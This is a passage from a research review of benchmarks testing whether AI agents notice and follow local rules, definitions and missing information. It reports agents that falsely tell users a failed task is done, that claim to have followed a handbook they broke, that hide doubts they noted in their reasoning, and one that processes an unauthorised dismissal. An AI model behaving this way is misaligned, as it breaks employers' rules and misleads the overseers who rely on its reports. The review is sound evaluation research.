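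Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 but the repeated ones with only 0.36 to 0.54. This gap follows partly from the researchers' definition of repeated errors as those with no disagreement. A detector trained on the model's internal activations also did worse on repeated errors, which is more informative. When trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, it scored 0.69 to 0.79 on repeated errors and 0.86 to 0.92 on varying ones.

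A second model could help catch errors if its own errors were different. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one, and that adding a second model's activations improved their detector. But in Wu and Xiao's invented vocabularies, DeepSeek also failed on 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 78% counts any error on the same question, not just the same error. One plausible reason for the contrast is that trivia errors often come from gaps in one model's knowledge, while models from different developers have all learned the same usual meaning of "trademark". Asking a second model is therefore probably a poor way to catch errors caused by a default norm that both models share.

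Wrong answer keys would also make models appear to fail on the same questions. They can't explain much of the overlap here, because GPT-6-astra got only 1.8% of these questions wrong when it had a definition.

A model's confidence can be informative once the model knows the local meaning. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, reports a confidence score for each answer. On the invented vocabularies, this score detected Jev's errors with an AUROC of 0.64 without a definition and 0.82 with one. On contracts, the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.87. The definition also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the improvement may not come entirely from better self-assessment. Still, the results suggest that a confidence score that works on well-documented tasks may not work when a definition is missing.

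A model's activations might indicate that information is missing even when its answers don't. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a gate that uses the activations to detect whether a question lacks necessary information. The gate picked out underspecified turns in a dialogue far more precisely than chance. However, unlike a math problem with a missing quantity, the trademark clause is a complete sentence with a complete ordinary meaning, so the activations may contain no trace of a definition the model has never seen.

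Asking a model whether a term has a special use in the corpus may work better than looking for doubt in its answers. When Wu and Xiao tried this, the model's replies separated redefined words from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.984. That test covered only 79 terms from vocabularies designed to contrast sharply, and the result didn't carry over to real text. For Reddit terms that the model labeled as special, the community's definition corrected an average of 29% of answers, compared with 27% for terms it labeled as ordinary. In the exchange documentation, the figures were 23% for special terms and 33% for ordinary ones.

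### Which information repairs the errors

DeepSeek V4 Flash answered the 761 vocabulary questions under four conditions: with no explanation of the term, with the original definition, with a short explanation that a model had drafted from the source, and with an explanation that DeepSeek itself wrote without seeing the source.

| Explanation given | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers made wrong |
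|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | | |
| Source definition | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| Drafted from the source | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
| DeepSeek's own | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

DeepSeek's own explanations of the terms switched 165 answers between right and wrong but raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the 180 questions that passed the screen for wording leaks, they lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 54.4%. DeepSeek had each term's domain when it wrote the explanations, so information about the general setting wasn't enough. An agent that reasons about what a term might mean at a particular firm has not checked the firm's definition, and it may produce a more detailed version of the default norm.

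Paraphrasing a definition can also make it less useful to a model. On 851 questions about Reddit glossary terms, the community's own entry raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's accuracy from 65.7% to 93.2%. A model's paraphrase raised it only to 79.0% and turned 58 right answers wrong, compared with 9 for the original. The comparison somewhat favors the original wording because the model that wrote the questions had seen that wording.

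In contracts, supplying the definition was often not enough. It raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy on the 1,500 questions from 78.7% to 84.0%, fixing 163 of the 320 original errors but making 83 right answers wrong. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and in one case the answer depended on a redacted exhibit. Wu and Xiao had a model classify the 157 original errors that remained. It attributed 53 to GPT-5.6-terra using the usual meaning despite the definition, 39 to defective questions, 35 to missing links with other material and 15 to inadequate definitions. Nobody verified these labels, so they are only a rough guide to the causes.

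The result was very different on a separate set of 671 contract questions written around the definitions themselves, where the original contract text raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. This is probably because a definition answers questions about its own content, while applying a clause to a case may also require an exhibit or another clause. For example, an agent that has looked up the meaning of "Trademarks" still has to open Exhibit A.

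An automatic search often misses the definition a question depends on, just as the company's document search missed the cost-center rule when an employee asked for notebooks. Wu and Xiao tried three search methods on contracts. Each returned eight passages, which included the needed definition only 29% to 44% of the time. A search for "Trademarks" can easily return clauses that use the word instead of the one that defines it. With one of these methods, accuracy on 1,200 questions rose from 82.1% to 88.2% when the system also supplied the definitions of all the defined terms it detected.

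Making a model rely more on the retrieved passages didn't help. Contrastive decoding, a technique that favors words the supplied text makes more likely, lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 74.7% to 71.9%. This is unsurprising if the passages usually don't contain the definition.

### Ranking questions by difficulty

Someone who writes a test needs to know which questions are likely to mislead a strong model, ideally without paying to run that model on all of them. Wu and Xiao give each question to a small open model without the definition and calculate a difficulty score:

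$$R = 1 - p(\text{keyed answer})$$

Here *p* is the probability that the small model assigns to the right option. If that probability is 8%, the question's score is 0.92.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the small model, this score had an AUROC of 0.848 for identifying which vocabulary questions DeepSeek V4 Flash got wrong, and 0.809 for GPT-6-astra. For DeepSeek's errors, the AUROC was 0.70 with a 0.5-billion-parameter small model and 0.87 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

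The researchers scored 6,529 contract questions, sorted them into five groups by difficulty and gave GPT-5.6-terra 300 from each. Its error rate rose from 1.0% in the easiest group to 52.3% in the hardest. The two hardest groups contained 23% of the questions but an estimated 66% of the errors, so a reviewer could find most of the errors by checking those groups first. Because the test overrepresented hard questions, GPT-5.6-terra's error rate on the 1,500 tested questions (21.3%) was higher than its estimated rate on the whole collection (13.2%).

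An agent can't use this score as a warning, because calculating it requires the right answer. Without that answer, the small model's own uncertainty detected DeepSeek's errors on redefined words with an AUROC of only 0.54. The score also mostly measures a question's overall difficulty rather than the effect of a local meaning, since it worked even better on words with their usual meaning (0.92 for DeepSeek). A tester could use it to choose which departures to include but would still need matched items to find out whether an agent recognizes them.

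### What the forced choice hides

All these questions required the model to choose one of four options, so a model that suspected "Trademarks" might have a special meaning could not flag the doubt, ask for the definition or look it up. The error rates therefore measure how often the default norm leads to a wrong answer, but not how often the models would apply that norm without comment if they were free to raise the issue.

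When a prompt names no country, how often models assume US rules can depend on whether they are told to give a single answer. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", without naming a country. They wrote each prompt in English and Chinese and classified every response by the country whose rules it used. Without further instructions, about 24% of the responses to English prompts used US rules alone, and about 46% named several countries without choosing one. When the models were told to give a single answer, the share of responses using US rules was 74.5%.

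For English prompts, demanding a single answer tripled the rate at which models used the most familiar country's rules. Multiple-choice tests make a similar demand, so they may greatly overstate how often a model would apply a default norm when answering freely. This may not hold for Chinese prompts, where about 51% of responses used mainland Chinese rules without the demand and 53.3% did with it. A Chinese speaker living in Canada could easily receive the wrong country's rules in either case.

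These percentages don't measure silent defaults exactly either. A response that used US rules but openly said so would still count as a US response. About a quarter of the unpressured English responses were generic, which avoids the wrong rule but doesn't necessarily show that the model suspected local rules might differ. The scoring guide in *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer people's requests for information, accounts for open warnings. It fails a response that relies on US law or agencies when the question gives no sign of a country, unless the response prominently says that the information is specific to the US or tells the user to verify the local rules. A test of the invoice agent could make the same exception when the agent flags its assumption.

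Models often answer when they are free to abstain, even if something is plainly missing. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that every model it tested often made up an answer instead of abstaining when the retrieved passages were inadequate. *AbstentionBench* (2025), whose subtitle says that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions, counts a request for clarification or a reply that covers several interpretations as an appropriate response to an underspecified question. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested open and closed models on problems with a missing premise. The models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of these problems, although they did well on the solvable versions. It is easier to notice that a problem lacks a necessary number than that a clause has a hidden definition, so these figures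 give little reason to expect models to abstain more often on the trademark question.

The unsound answer keys described earlier are another limitation. Removing the 14 questions that Wu and Xiao judged invalid or poorly supported changed the difficulty score's AUROCs by at most 0.002, but removing so few questions out of thousands couldn't have changed them much. The invented vocabularies are the most trustworthy set, because the models answered nearly all of those questions correctly when shown a definition.

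The study also doesn't show how often missing definitions matter in ordinary work. On an existing test in which models extract clauses from contracts, adding definitions changed the score by at most 0.3 points. On another, in which models judge whether a statement follows from a contract, it changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points. A model can find the clause on trademarks without knowing exactly which names count as trademarks. The diagnostic questions target cases where the exact boundary decides the answer, and these could be a small part of what people ask about contracts.

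Finally, a model may suspect that something is missing but give an answer that conceals its doubt. Gu and colleagues examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking after training it on problems with missing premises. The model identified the missing information in its reasoning in 77.8% of cases, but abstained in its final answer in only 63.6%. The Claude Opus 4.6 example in *X-SYNTH* follows the same pattern. The model marked "FZ" and "PO" as unknown in its reasoning, but reported that there were no new business opportunities to file. The seller would have had no reason to suspect that it hadn't understood the email. Testers who can read the reasoning should record doubts that appear only there separately from flags, because such doubts give the user no chance to step in.

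## Whether agents consult the documents that hold the rule

Unlike the models in the multiple-choice tests, an agent at work can usually look things up. At the firm with the two-signature rule, the payments policy is on the shared drive. To handle the €900 invoice correctly, the agent has to recognize that a document may matter, find it, pick the clause that applies, follow that clause instead of its default norm, and keep following it for the rest of the job. A failure at each step leaves a different trace in the agent's log, which records its actions and what its tools returned.

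| Step | Trace of a failure in the log |
|---|---|
| Suspecting that a document matters | The agent pays without searching for or opening any policy |
| Finding the document | It searches for "supplier invoice", opens files that don't contain the rule, and pays |
| Picking the clause | It opens the payments policy but relies on a clause about refunds |
| Letting the clause override the default norm | The two-signature clause appears in the log, and the agent pays on one approval anyway |
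| Keeping to the clause | It holds the first invoice but pays the ninth on one approval |

A tester should assign each wrong payment to the earliest step that failed, because the remedy depends on which step that was. A better search engine, for example, won't help an agent that never searches. The log also has to include the text the agent received, since an agent can open a 40-page policy and read only the first page. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Unfinished-Bench* with a program that looked for the last line of the relevant section in a tool's output.

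### Whether agents look without being told to

Most tests of document use tell the agent that a document governs the task, so they can't measure whether the agent would suspect this by itself. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, let the agent decide whether to consult the documentation. They built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. On the task list, for example, priority 1 was the highest in one version and the lowest in the other. The agent could always find the documentation with one search, and the services accepted wrong entries without an error message.

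Agents new to a service searched the documentation in every run in which only the documentation listed the fields to fill in, but in 70% of runs when the uncertainty was about what a number meant. The reason may be that an agent can't proceed without knowing a field's name, whereas a priority from 1 to 4 seems to need no explanation. Redefined words may have been harder than invented ones for the same reason.

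Agents mostly stopped checking after one successful task with a service, searching the documents in at most 6% of runs. If the service had changed since that task, they completed 26–49% of tasks, compared with 88–100% for agents that had not used it before. In one case, an agent entered a meeting's participants under the old field name, "attendees", although the tool definition in its context listed "guests", and the calendar stored an event with no participants. In 347 of 348 failed runs of this kind, the agent told the user that the task was done.

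An agent can therefore come to treat a local rule it remembers as a new default norm. Checking only once per firm saves effort, but the agent can then miss a later change to the firm's rule. These results also suggest a problem with the advice to run each test item in a fresh session, because an agent may check much less often after a month of use than it did in the test. However, the services in this study were artificial, and none of the six models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

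Agents consult documentation when told to, at least for a while. When Xu and colleagues put an instruction to read the documentation in the system prompt, agents followed it in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final ones. When the instruction was in the final request, every agent searched. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents with a standing instruction to consult a tool containing their organization's current policy. They retrieved the policy in nearly every trial, and the main remaining failure was in carrying it out. For instance, some models described an extension without calling the tool that records the offer. An agent tested with such an instruction could have a nearly perfect look-up rate even if it would never have suspected on its own that a policy existed.

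*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) used records of coding sessions to examine 1,615 occasions on which agents consulted documentation. It classed 62.5% as self-initiated and only 9.7% as responses to a failure. Because the sample includes only occasions when agents looked, it can't be used to estimate how often they should have looked but didn't.

### Finding the right document

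An agent that decides to look may still read too little. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long healthcare workflows, compared the policies that each task required with the ones the agent opened. Over 6,750 trials, agents opened an average of 29.3% of the required policies. They tended to violate policy in trials where they had read little, and to make clinical reasoning errors in trials where they had read a lot. The 29.3% may be somewhat too low because, in one area of the benchmark, the required policies are decision-tree steps with opaque code names, which agents rarely reproduced word for word.

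Customer-service tasks separate finding a rule from using it more cleanly. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank with 698 internal documents and 97 tasks. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card. The bank's policy for that card and the customer's transaction history require the agent to cancel it, although freezing it is the obvious response. The documents also name many of the tools the agent needs, so it can't complete most tasks without searching. The test is therefore a better measure of whether agents can find documents than of whether they suspect that the documents matter.

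The researchers also ran a version in which the agent received exactly the documents it needed. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 39.7% of tasks in this version, so about 60% of its attempts failed even though it had the right documents. When it had to search the files itself, it completed 24.7%. GPT-5.2's completion rate dropped less, from 32.7% to 25.5%, the highest rate of any model that had to search.

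Finding the right documents depends on the agent's skill at searching as well as on the search engine. With the same engine, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the documents it needed, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning found 28%. Putting all 698 documents in the prompt instead did not help, and the best models completed only about 12% of tasks. An agent may have more trouble using a rule included somewhere in 200,000 tokens of text than one it has to search for.

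Some agents assumed an answer even though they had a search tool. In one task, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus without naming a type of account. Many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and recommended several, although the bank's documents described referral programs for other accounts too. Shi and colleagues put about 23% of failures in a category that covers both such assumptions and inefficient searching. A language model drafted the explanations behind these categories, so the percentage is approximate. All the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may search better.

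### Applying a handbook throughout a job

The benchmark in *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) has 65 tasks set at ten fictional companies in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. Agents work with files, email and usually chat. Each task has its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages, and finding it is the easier part of the task. Experts wrote ten base handbooks, and the task builders then changed some rules for every task, such as who can approve a dismissal or how long a lab result stays valid. An agent that relied on a version it had seen before would get some of the rules wrong.

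The requests in HANDBOOK.md mention the handbook openly. One request is to handle the day's unread emails according to the handbook's instructions. The system prompt reproduced in the paper also tells the agent to read the relevant files first and not to ask the user for more information. HANDBOOK.md therefore tests whether agents can find and apply rules, and an agent that never suspected a local rule on its own could still get a perfect score. To test recognition, a tester could delete the instruction to read files and every mention of the handbook, then count how often the agent still opens it.

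Scoring uses 824 programmed checks. Of these, 592 test whether the agent did something the job required, and 232 test whether it avoided something forbidden. A run passes only if it passes every check for that job. Panavas and colleagues tested 30 configurations of 20 models, and as of July 2026 the best was Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, with 36.2%. The best model from any other developer, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 23.5%. When the benchmark came out a month earlier, Surge AI reported that no model passed more than 25%.

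An agent can follow most of the rules and still have a low pass rate. A job has about 13 checks on average, so an agent with an independent 92% chance of passing each one would complete only about a third of jobs without a mistake. Allowing one missed check per run raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 21.9% to about 46%. However, the missed check was often an approval or a hold, which may be the rule the company cares about most.

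The failed runs include breakdowns at different points:

- At a pharmacy, lab results were valid for six months. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request that relied on a result one day too old. It never opened the lab report, although the date was in the file's name.
- At a university, only two named people could authorize a dismissal. A vice president who was neither of them ordered one by email. In one run, GPT-5.5 searched for the required authorization, found none and processed the dismissal anyway.
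- In a finance department, expenses above $5,000 needed a manager's approval. An analyst had approved his own $7,500 expense. Claude Opus 4.8 looked him up, then confused him with the finance controller in its reasoning and cleared the expense.

In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook, so a tester who relied on those reports would miss almost all of the failures. The paper doesn't give counts for each kind of failure, so its examples can't show which step fails most often.

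Surge AI, which created the benchmark, sells data for training and testing models, and the benchmark's tasks can also serve as training environments. The company therefore has a commercial interest in a test that current models fail. But it has published the tasks and scoring programs, so other researchers can check whether the failures are real.

### Reading a rule and acting against it

In the university dismissal case, the agent found the rule but didn't base its decision on it. Lee and colleagues studied this problem directly by putting the same rule in two places. In one version of a task, the user stated the rule in the request. In the other, the request referred to an internal document that contained the rule. In both versions, the agent could fully complete the task only by breaking the rule.

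All 12 open models in the study broke the rule more often when it was in the document, on average several times as often. In nearly all of these violations, the relevant section had already appeared in a tool's output. In most of the runs the researchers examined more closely, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Half of the models seldom broke a rule from either source, and the study included no closed models.

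One explanation is that models give more weight to what a user tells them than to what they read in a file. Another is that the user's version was easier to apply because it also named the items the rule covered, while an agent that read the document had to identify them using other tools. In either case, the run of a recognition test in which the user states the rule may overestimate how well an agent will follow a rule it finds for itself. A tester can correct for this by adding a run in which the agent opens the policy file before it receives the invoice.

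Agents can also fail to act on conflicting information that isn't a rule. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 tasks with three kinds of conflict. In the first, a user's claim contradicts common knowledge, as when a user says that sushi comes from Korea and asks for an import tariff on that basis. In the second, the name a shopper gives doesn't match the name on the account. In the third, contact records disagree, and the user asks for one that is out of date. The agents had policies for handling these cases, such as requiring a shopper's details to match, but nothing warned them that a particular task contained a conflict.

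The table gives the share of tasks that each model handled correctly, after human reviewers had checked the results.

| Model | False claim (71 tasks) | Mismatched identity (93 tasks) | Outdated record (74 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | 51% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7% | 51% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 73% | 57% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 38% | 46% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 12% | 23% |
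| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 51% | 19% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 18% | 65% | 70% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 62% | 66% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 68% | 38% | 67% |

No model did well on all three kinds of conflict, and a good score on one was a poor predictor of scores on the others. To pass, an agent had to point out the conflict and avoid exposing or changing protected information, so the scores combine noticing a problem with acting on it. The researchers' examples show the two separately. Most agents calculated the sushi tariff for Korea with no sign of noticing a problem. On questions about the birthplaces of historical figures, agents began to reason correctly only when the user sounded less sure. They seem to have known the right answer but not to have checked the user's claim against it. In a task with an outdated phone number, some models correctly concluded that the number was no longer in use, but GPT-5.1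 and others used it when the user insisted.

These results bear only indirectly on local rules. In the sushi task, the model's general knowledge is right and the user is wrong, whereas general knowledge misleads when a local rule departs from the norm. An agent that always trusted its general knowledge would do well on the sushi task and badly at the two-signature firm. Every task contains a conflict, so the benchmark has no matched items without one that could identify an agent that questions everything. The outdated phone number is the most relevant case because it shows that an agent can recognize a problem, find the right answer and still abandon it under pressure. A colleague who keeps asking for the €900 payment might have the same effect.

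### Inferring conventions from a repository

Many software projects never write their conventions down, but a coding agent can infer them from the existing files. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to add a feature to a small web application. The study tested six choices between two options that worked equally well, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. The researchers first removed all relevant examples to find each agent's default, and the agents chose the same option in 359 of 360 runs. When every existing example used the other option, the agents followed the examples in 359 of 360 runs.

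The task description told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, so this reversal shows that they can infer a local convention when told to look for one. The researchers also tested the agents on four real open-source projects, without guidance about the choice itself. The agents followed the nearby code in all 945 working solutions that involved error handling and in 85% of the 417 that involved the format of a response.

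Agents adopted the unusual option 96% of the time when three files for the same part of the application used it, but 4% of the time when the three files belonged to a neighboring part. In one set of 45 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always had the neighboring files in view, and in 22 of those runs it explicitly discussed the difference. It judged that the other convention didn't apply. That judgment is often sensible, though an agent can't tell from the code alone whether the difference is deliberate.

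When the nearby files disagreed with one another, small changes had large effects on the agent's choice. When two of three files used the unusual option, GPT-6 Sol adopted it in none of 15 runs or in all 15, depending on which two files they were. A tester who tried only one arrangement could easily have concluded that the agent always recognizes the convention, or that it never does.

An agent can also generalize a convention too far. In Jinja, a tool for generating web pages, several functions return a special "undefined" value when they receive an empty list, but others don't. An agent that had read only functions that do this might assume they all do. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that guards against this error by proposing a convention, listing all the code the convention could apply to, and searching that code for counterexamples.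 An agent with access to past payments could similarly look for any that went out with only one signature.

Conventions seem to be harder for agents to follow in real projects than in these experiments. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites research finding that agents' contributions needed substantial revision to meet project conventions. One possible reason is that some rules can't be inferred from existing code. For example, some projects ban contributions written with AI or require contributors to disclose AI use. A file written under such a rule looks like any other, so an agent that studies only the code has no reason to suspect the rule exists.

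## Whether agents ask a person when information is missing

An agent can't look up a rule that nobody has written down. For example, a finance manager may know that one supplier's invoices need extra scrutiny, and the agent can learn this only by asking her.

Most research on whether agents ask for information uses tasks where something is visibly missing. If the €900 invoice arrived without the supplier's bank account number, for example, the agent couldn't pay it and could hardly overlook the gap. But an agent that has never heard of the two-signature rule can complete the payment form and receive the bank's confirmation without noticing that anything is missing, because it already has a default norm for how many approvals a payment needs. The research is therefore only indirect evidence about local rules, though it does show how readily agents ask people when they have an obvious reason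 to.

### Planting gaps in coding and database tasks

HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI released in April 2026, tests whether agents can tell which gaps in their information they can fill themselves and which they have to ask someone else about. Half of its 300 tasks involve programming, and half involve writing database queries. The researchers chose existing tasks that leading models could usually solve. Annotators then added three to five gaps, which the paper calls *blockers*, to each task, for a total of 1,131.

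Missing information accounts for 42% of the blockers. In one task, for example, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told how short a quick stop is. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about countries in the Middle East, a region that people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools when the schools named are in southern California.

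Agents discover many of these gaps only after they start work. An agent may have to open a table and see seven similar rating columns before it realizes that it doesn't know which one the user means. This explains why Claude Opus 4.6 asked about so few gaps when it couldn't inspect the database. Its recall fell least for contradictions, which often appear in the request itself.

The agent can question a simulated colleague, played by the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The simulator compares each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the simulator provides the missing information. Otherwise it replies only "irrelevant question". If a question covers two gaps, the simulator answers for only one of them, and it doesn't answer very broad questions. On the benchmark's website, Trinh and colleagues say that the system prompt tells the agent about this colleague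 and instructs it to ask about anything it can't resolve from its environment. The test therefore can't show whether an agent would think of asking without that instruction.

The researchers kept a task only if models completed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model completed it about 90% of the time when given all the answers. If an agent completes a task when given the answers but fails when it has to ask for them, it probably asked too little or asked the wrong things.

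### How Ask-F1 works

Ask-F1 applies the F1 score from the invoice example to an agent's questions. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two.

In an example from the paper, a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions. Four of the questions each resolve a different gap, so recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times 0.08 \times 0.80}{0.08 + 0.80} \approx 14.5\%$$

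The ordinary average of 80% and 8% is 44%. Ask-F1 is much lower because the agent asks 12.5 questions for each useful one. Even if one more of its 50 questions had resolved the fifth gap, its score would have been only 18.2%.

An agent therefore can't easily get a good Ask-F1 by asking the colleague a large number of questions. But every task in HiL-Bench has at least three gaps, so the score doesn't show whether an agent also interrupts people when nothing is missing. The benchmark has no equivalent of matched items, which here would be tasks with no missing information.

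Agents seem to have trouble recognizing when no information is missing. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents struggled to distinguish complete instructions from incomplete ones, and that their main difficulty was knowing when to ask. When the agents did interact with the user about incomplete instructions, they obtained important information, and their performance improved by up to 74% compared with working alone.

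### What HiL-Bench found

Trinh and colleagues counted a task as completed if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Tasks and model | Completed with full information | Completed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
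| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Programming: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Programming: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Programming: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Programming: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

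Completion rates understate how well the models noticed gaps, because an agent has to resolve every gap to complete a task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% of the gaps in database tasks, which have about four gaps each. If it resolved each gap independently at that rate, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on about 36% of tasks. Its actual completion rate was 39.3%, so its fall from 90.7% is roughly what one would expect from an agent that misses two gaps in five.

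The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives less than 1%, but the model completed 17.3% of database tasks. Its questions were probably concentrated in certain tasks, or some of its guesses were lucky. Recall is the more useful column for studying recognition.

A language model sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by cause, and the causes differed between model families. OpenAI's models asked the fewest questions, averaging fewer than two per task. They usually called the right tool but gave it wrong details, and having someone to ask barely changed their mistakes. When a user wanted to find mentorship badges, for example, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. This pattern is the most like a silent default, because the agent acts confidently on an assumption it hasn't checked.

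Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck on a database task but submitted an answer anyway. In one group of 20 failures where it could not ask a person, it did this in 9. It did the same in 8 of 20 failures where it could ask. These numbers are small, but they fit the earlier evidence that models can doubt an answer and still give it.

On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the colleague an average of 6.6 questions and resolved 59.2% of the gaps, while Claude asked 4.5 and resolved slightly more. Having someone to ask also changed how Gemini failed. When it couldn't ask, 28 of its 50 tool-use failures on database tasks came from never taking the critical step, whereas when it could, 14 of 17 came from taking a step with wrong details.

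Trinh and colleagues regard these patterns as stable traits of each model family because they found them in both kinds of task, but evidence from other versions makes this doubtful. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) gave agents 285 long tasks with information removed and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Testers should therefore measure each new version rather than assume it asks as often as its predecessor.

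### Training a model to ask, and newer models

Trinh and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for what it does. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a planted gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also gained points equal to the fraction of the gaps it had found, such as 0.25 for finding one of four.

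From these numbers one can work out when the reward favors asking. If a task has four gaps and a question has probability *p* of finding a new one, its expected reward is

$$0.55p - 0.1(1-p) = 0.65p - 0.1$$

The model gains by asking whenever *p* is above about 15%, so it gains even if five of every six questions turn out to be irrelevant. A company whose staff have little time for questions would want a larger penalty for asking.

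Trinh and colleagues trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, and held back 30 tasks of each kind for testing. Precision, recall and completion rates all improved. Each version also improved, though by less, on the kind of task it hadn't trained on. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, since rules of thumb about databases wouldn't help it write software.

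The transfer makes this plausible, but the model could simply have learned that something is always missing and that narrow questions get answers, since the same procedure produced both sets of tasks and left several gaps in every task. A tester could check this by giving the trained model complete tasks and counting its questions.

Newer models score much higher on HiL-Bench. In the paper's appendix, GPT-5.5 completes 29% of tasks across both kinds, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.6, and its recall and precision are both 53%. By October 2026, Scale Labs was listing scores of 79.67 for Muse Wonder 1.0, 66.89 for Muse Spark 1.3 and 65.32 for GPT-6 Astra on its leaderboard. Scale Labs doesn't name the measure there, but the leaderboard's earlier scores matched the completion rates.

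If the new scores are also completion rates, the best model now completes most of the tasks it could be expected to complete with full information, and the paper's claim that every frontier model recovers only a fraction of its full-information performance is out of date. Some of the improvement may come from training on similar tasks, because 200 of the 300 tasks are public and the paper describes an effective training reward. Such training might make an agent very good at asking what an undefined term like "pit stop" means without making it any better at suspecting that a local rule requires two signatures.

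### Asking without a reminder, and searching instead

Agents ask more when someone reminds them that a request may be unclear. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, measured this with DiscoBench, a set of 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, that agents answer by searching the web. Each question contains one to three planted ambiguities, such as a description that fits several films. A simulated user can supply a clue that resolves each ambiguity.

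Ten models completed the test both with and without a prompt reminding them to look out for ambiguity and ask when necessary. Without the reminder, they asked between 0.07 and 0.84 questions per task, although tasks had 2.2 ambiguities on average. With it, they asked between 0.42 and 1.40. Their average F1 for asking at the right points rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, but the share of final answers they got right rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. HiL-Bench's prompt also tells agents to ask, so its results are probably closer to what agents do after a reminder.

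Models that rarely ask questions may still ask good ones. Without a reminder, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 94.7% of them were on target. A developer who measured only question quality would not notice how rarely the model asked.

Tao and colleagues also compared searching with asking. On 146 ambiguous steps, agents that guessed straight away were right an average of 56.5% of the time. Agents that searched heavily before guessing were right 51.9% of the time, and agents that searched and then asked completed 93.4% of the steps. If a search finds three films that fit a description, only the user can say which one they have in mind.

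Guesses made after searching differed little from guesses made without searching, and agents probably searched more on the harder steps, where they were more likely to fail anyway. The results therefore don't show that searching makes guesses worse. The benefit of asking is much clearer, though the simulated user always had a useful clue, and a real colleague might not.

An agent can sometimes find a local rule by searching instead of asking. The finance manager knows the two-signature rule, but it may also be in the payments policy, which the agent can read without interrupting anyone. HiL-Bench excludes this option by requiring that only the simulated colleague have the missing information. An agent at work has to decide whether to search documents or ask a person, and neither benchmark tests that decision.

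Agents also ask less often when the person seems harder to interrupt. Pu and colleagues varied the description of the simulated user from a readily available supervisor to a busy executive. Agents asked the executive fewer questions and gained more from each, but were more likely to fail the task. Whether asking less is worth that risk depends on how serious a mistake would be. Testers comparing two agents should at least give both the same description of the person they can ask.

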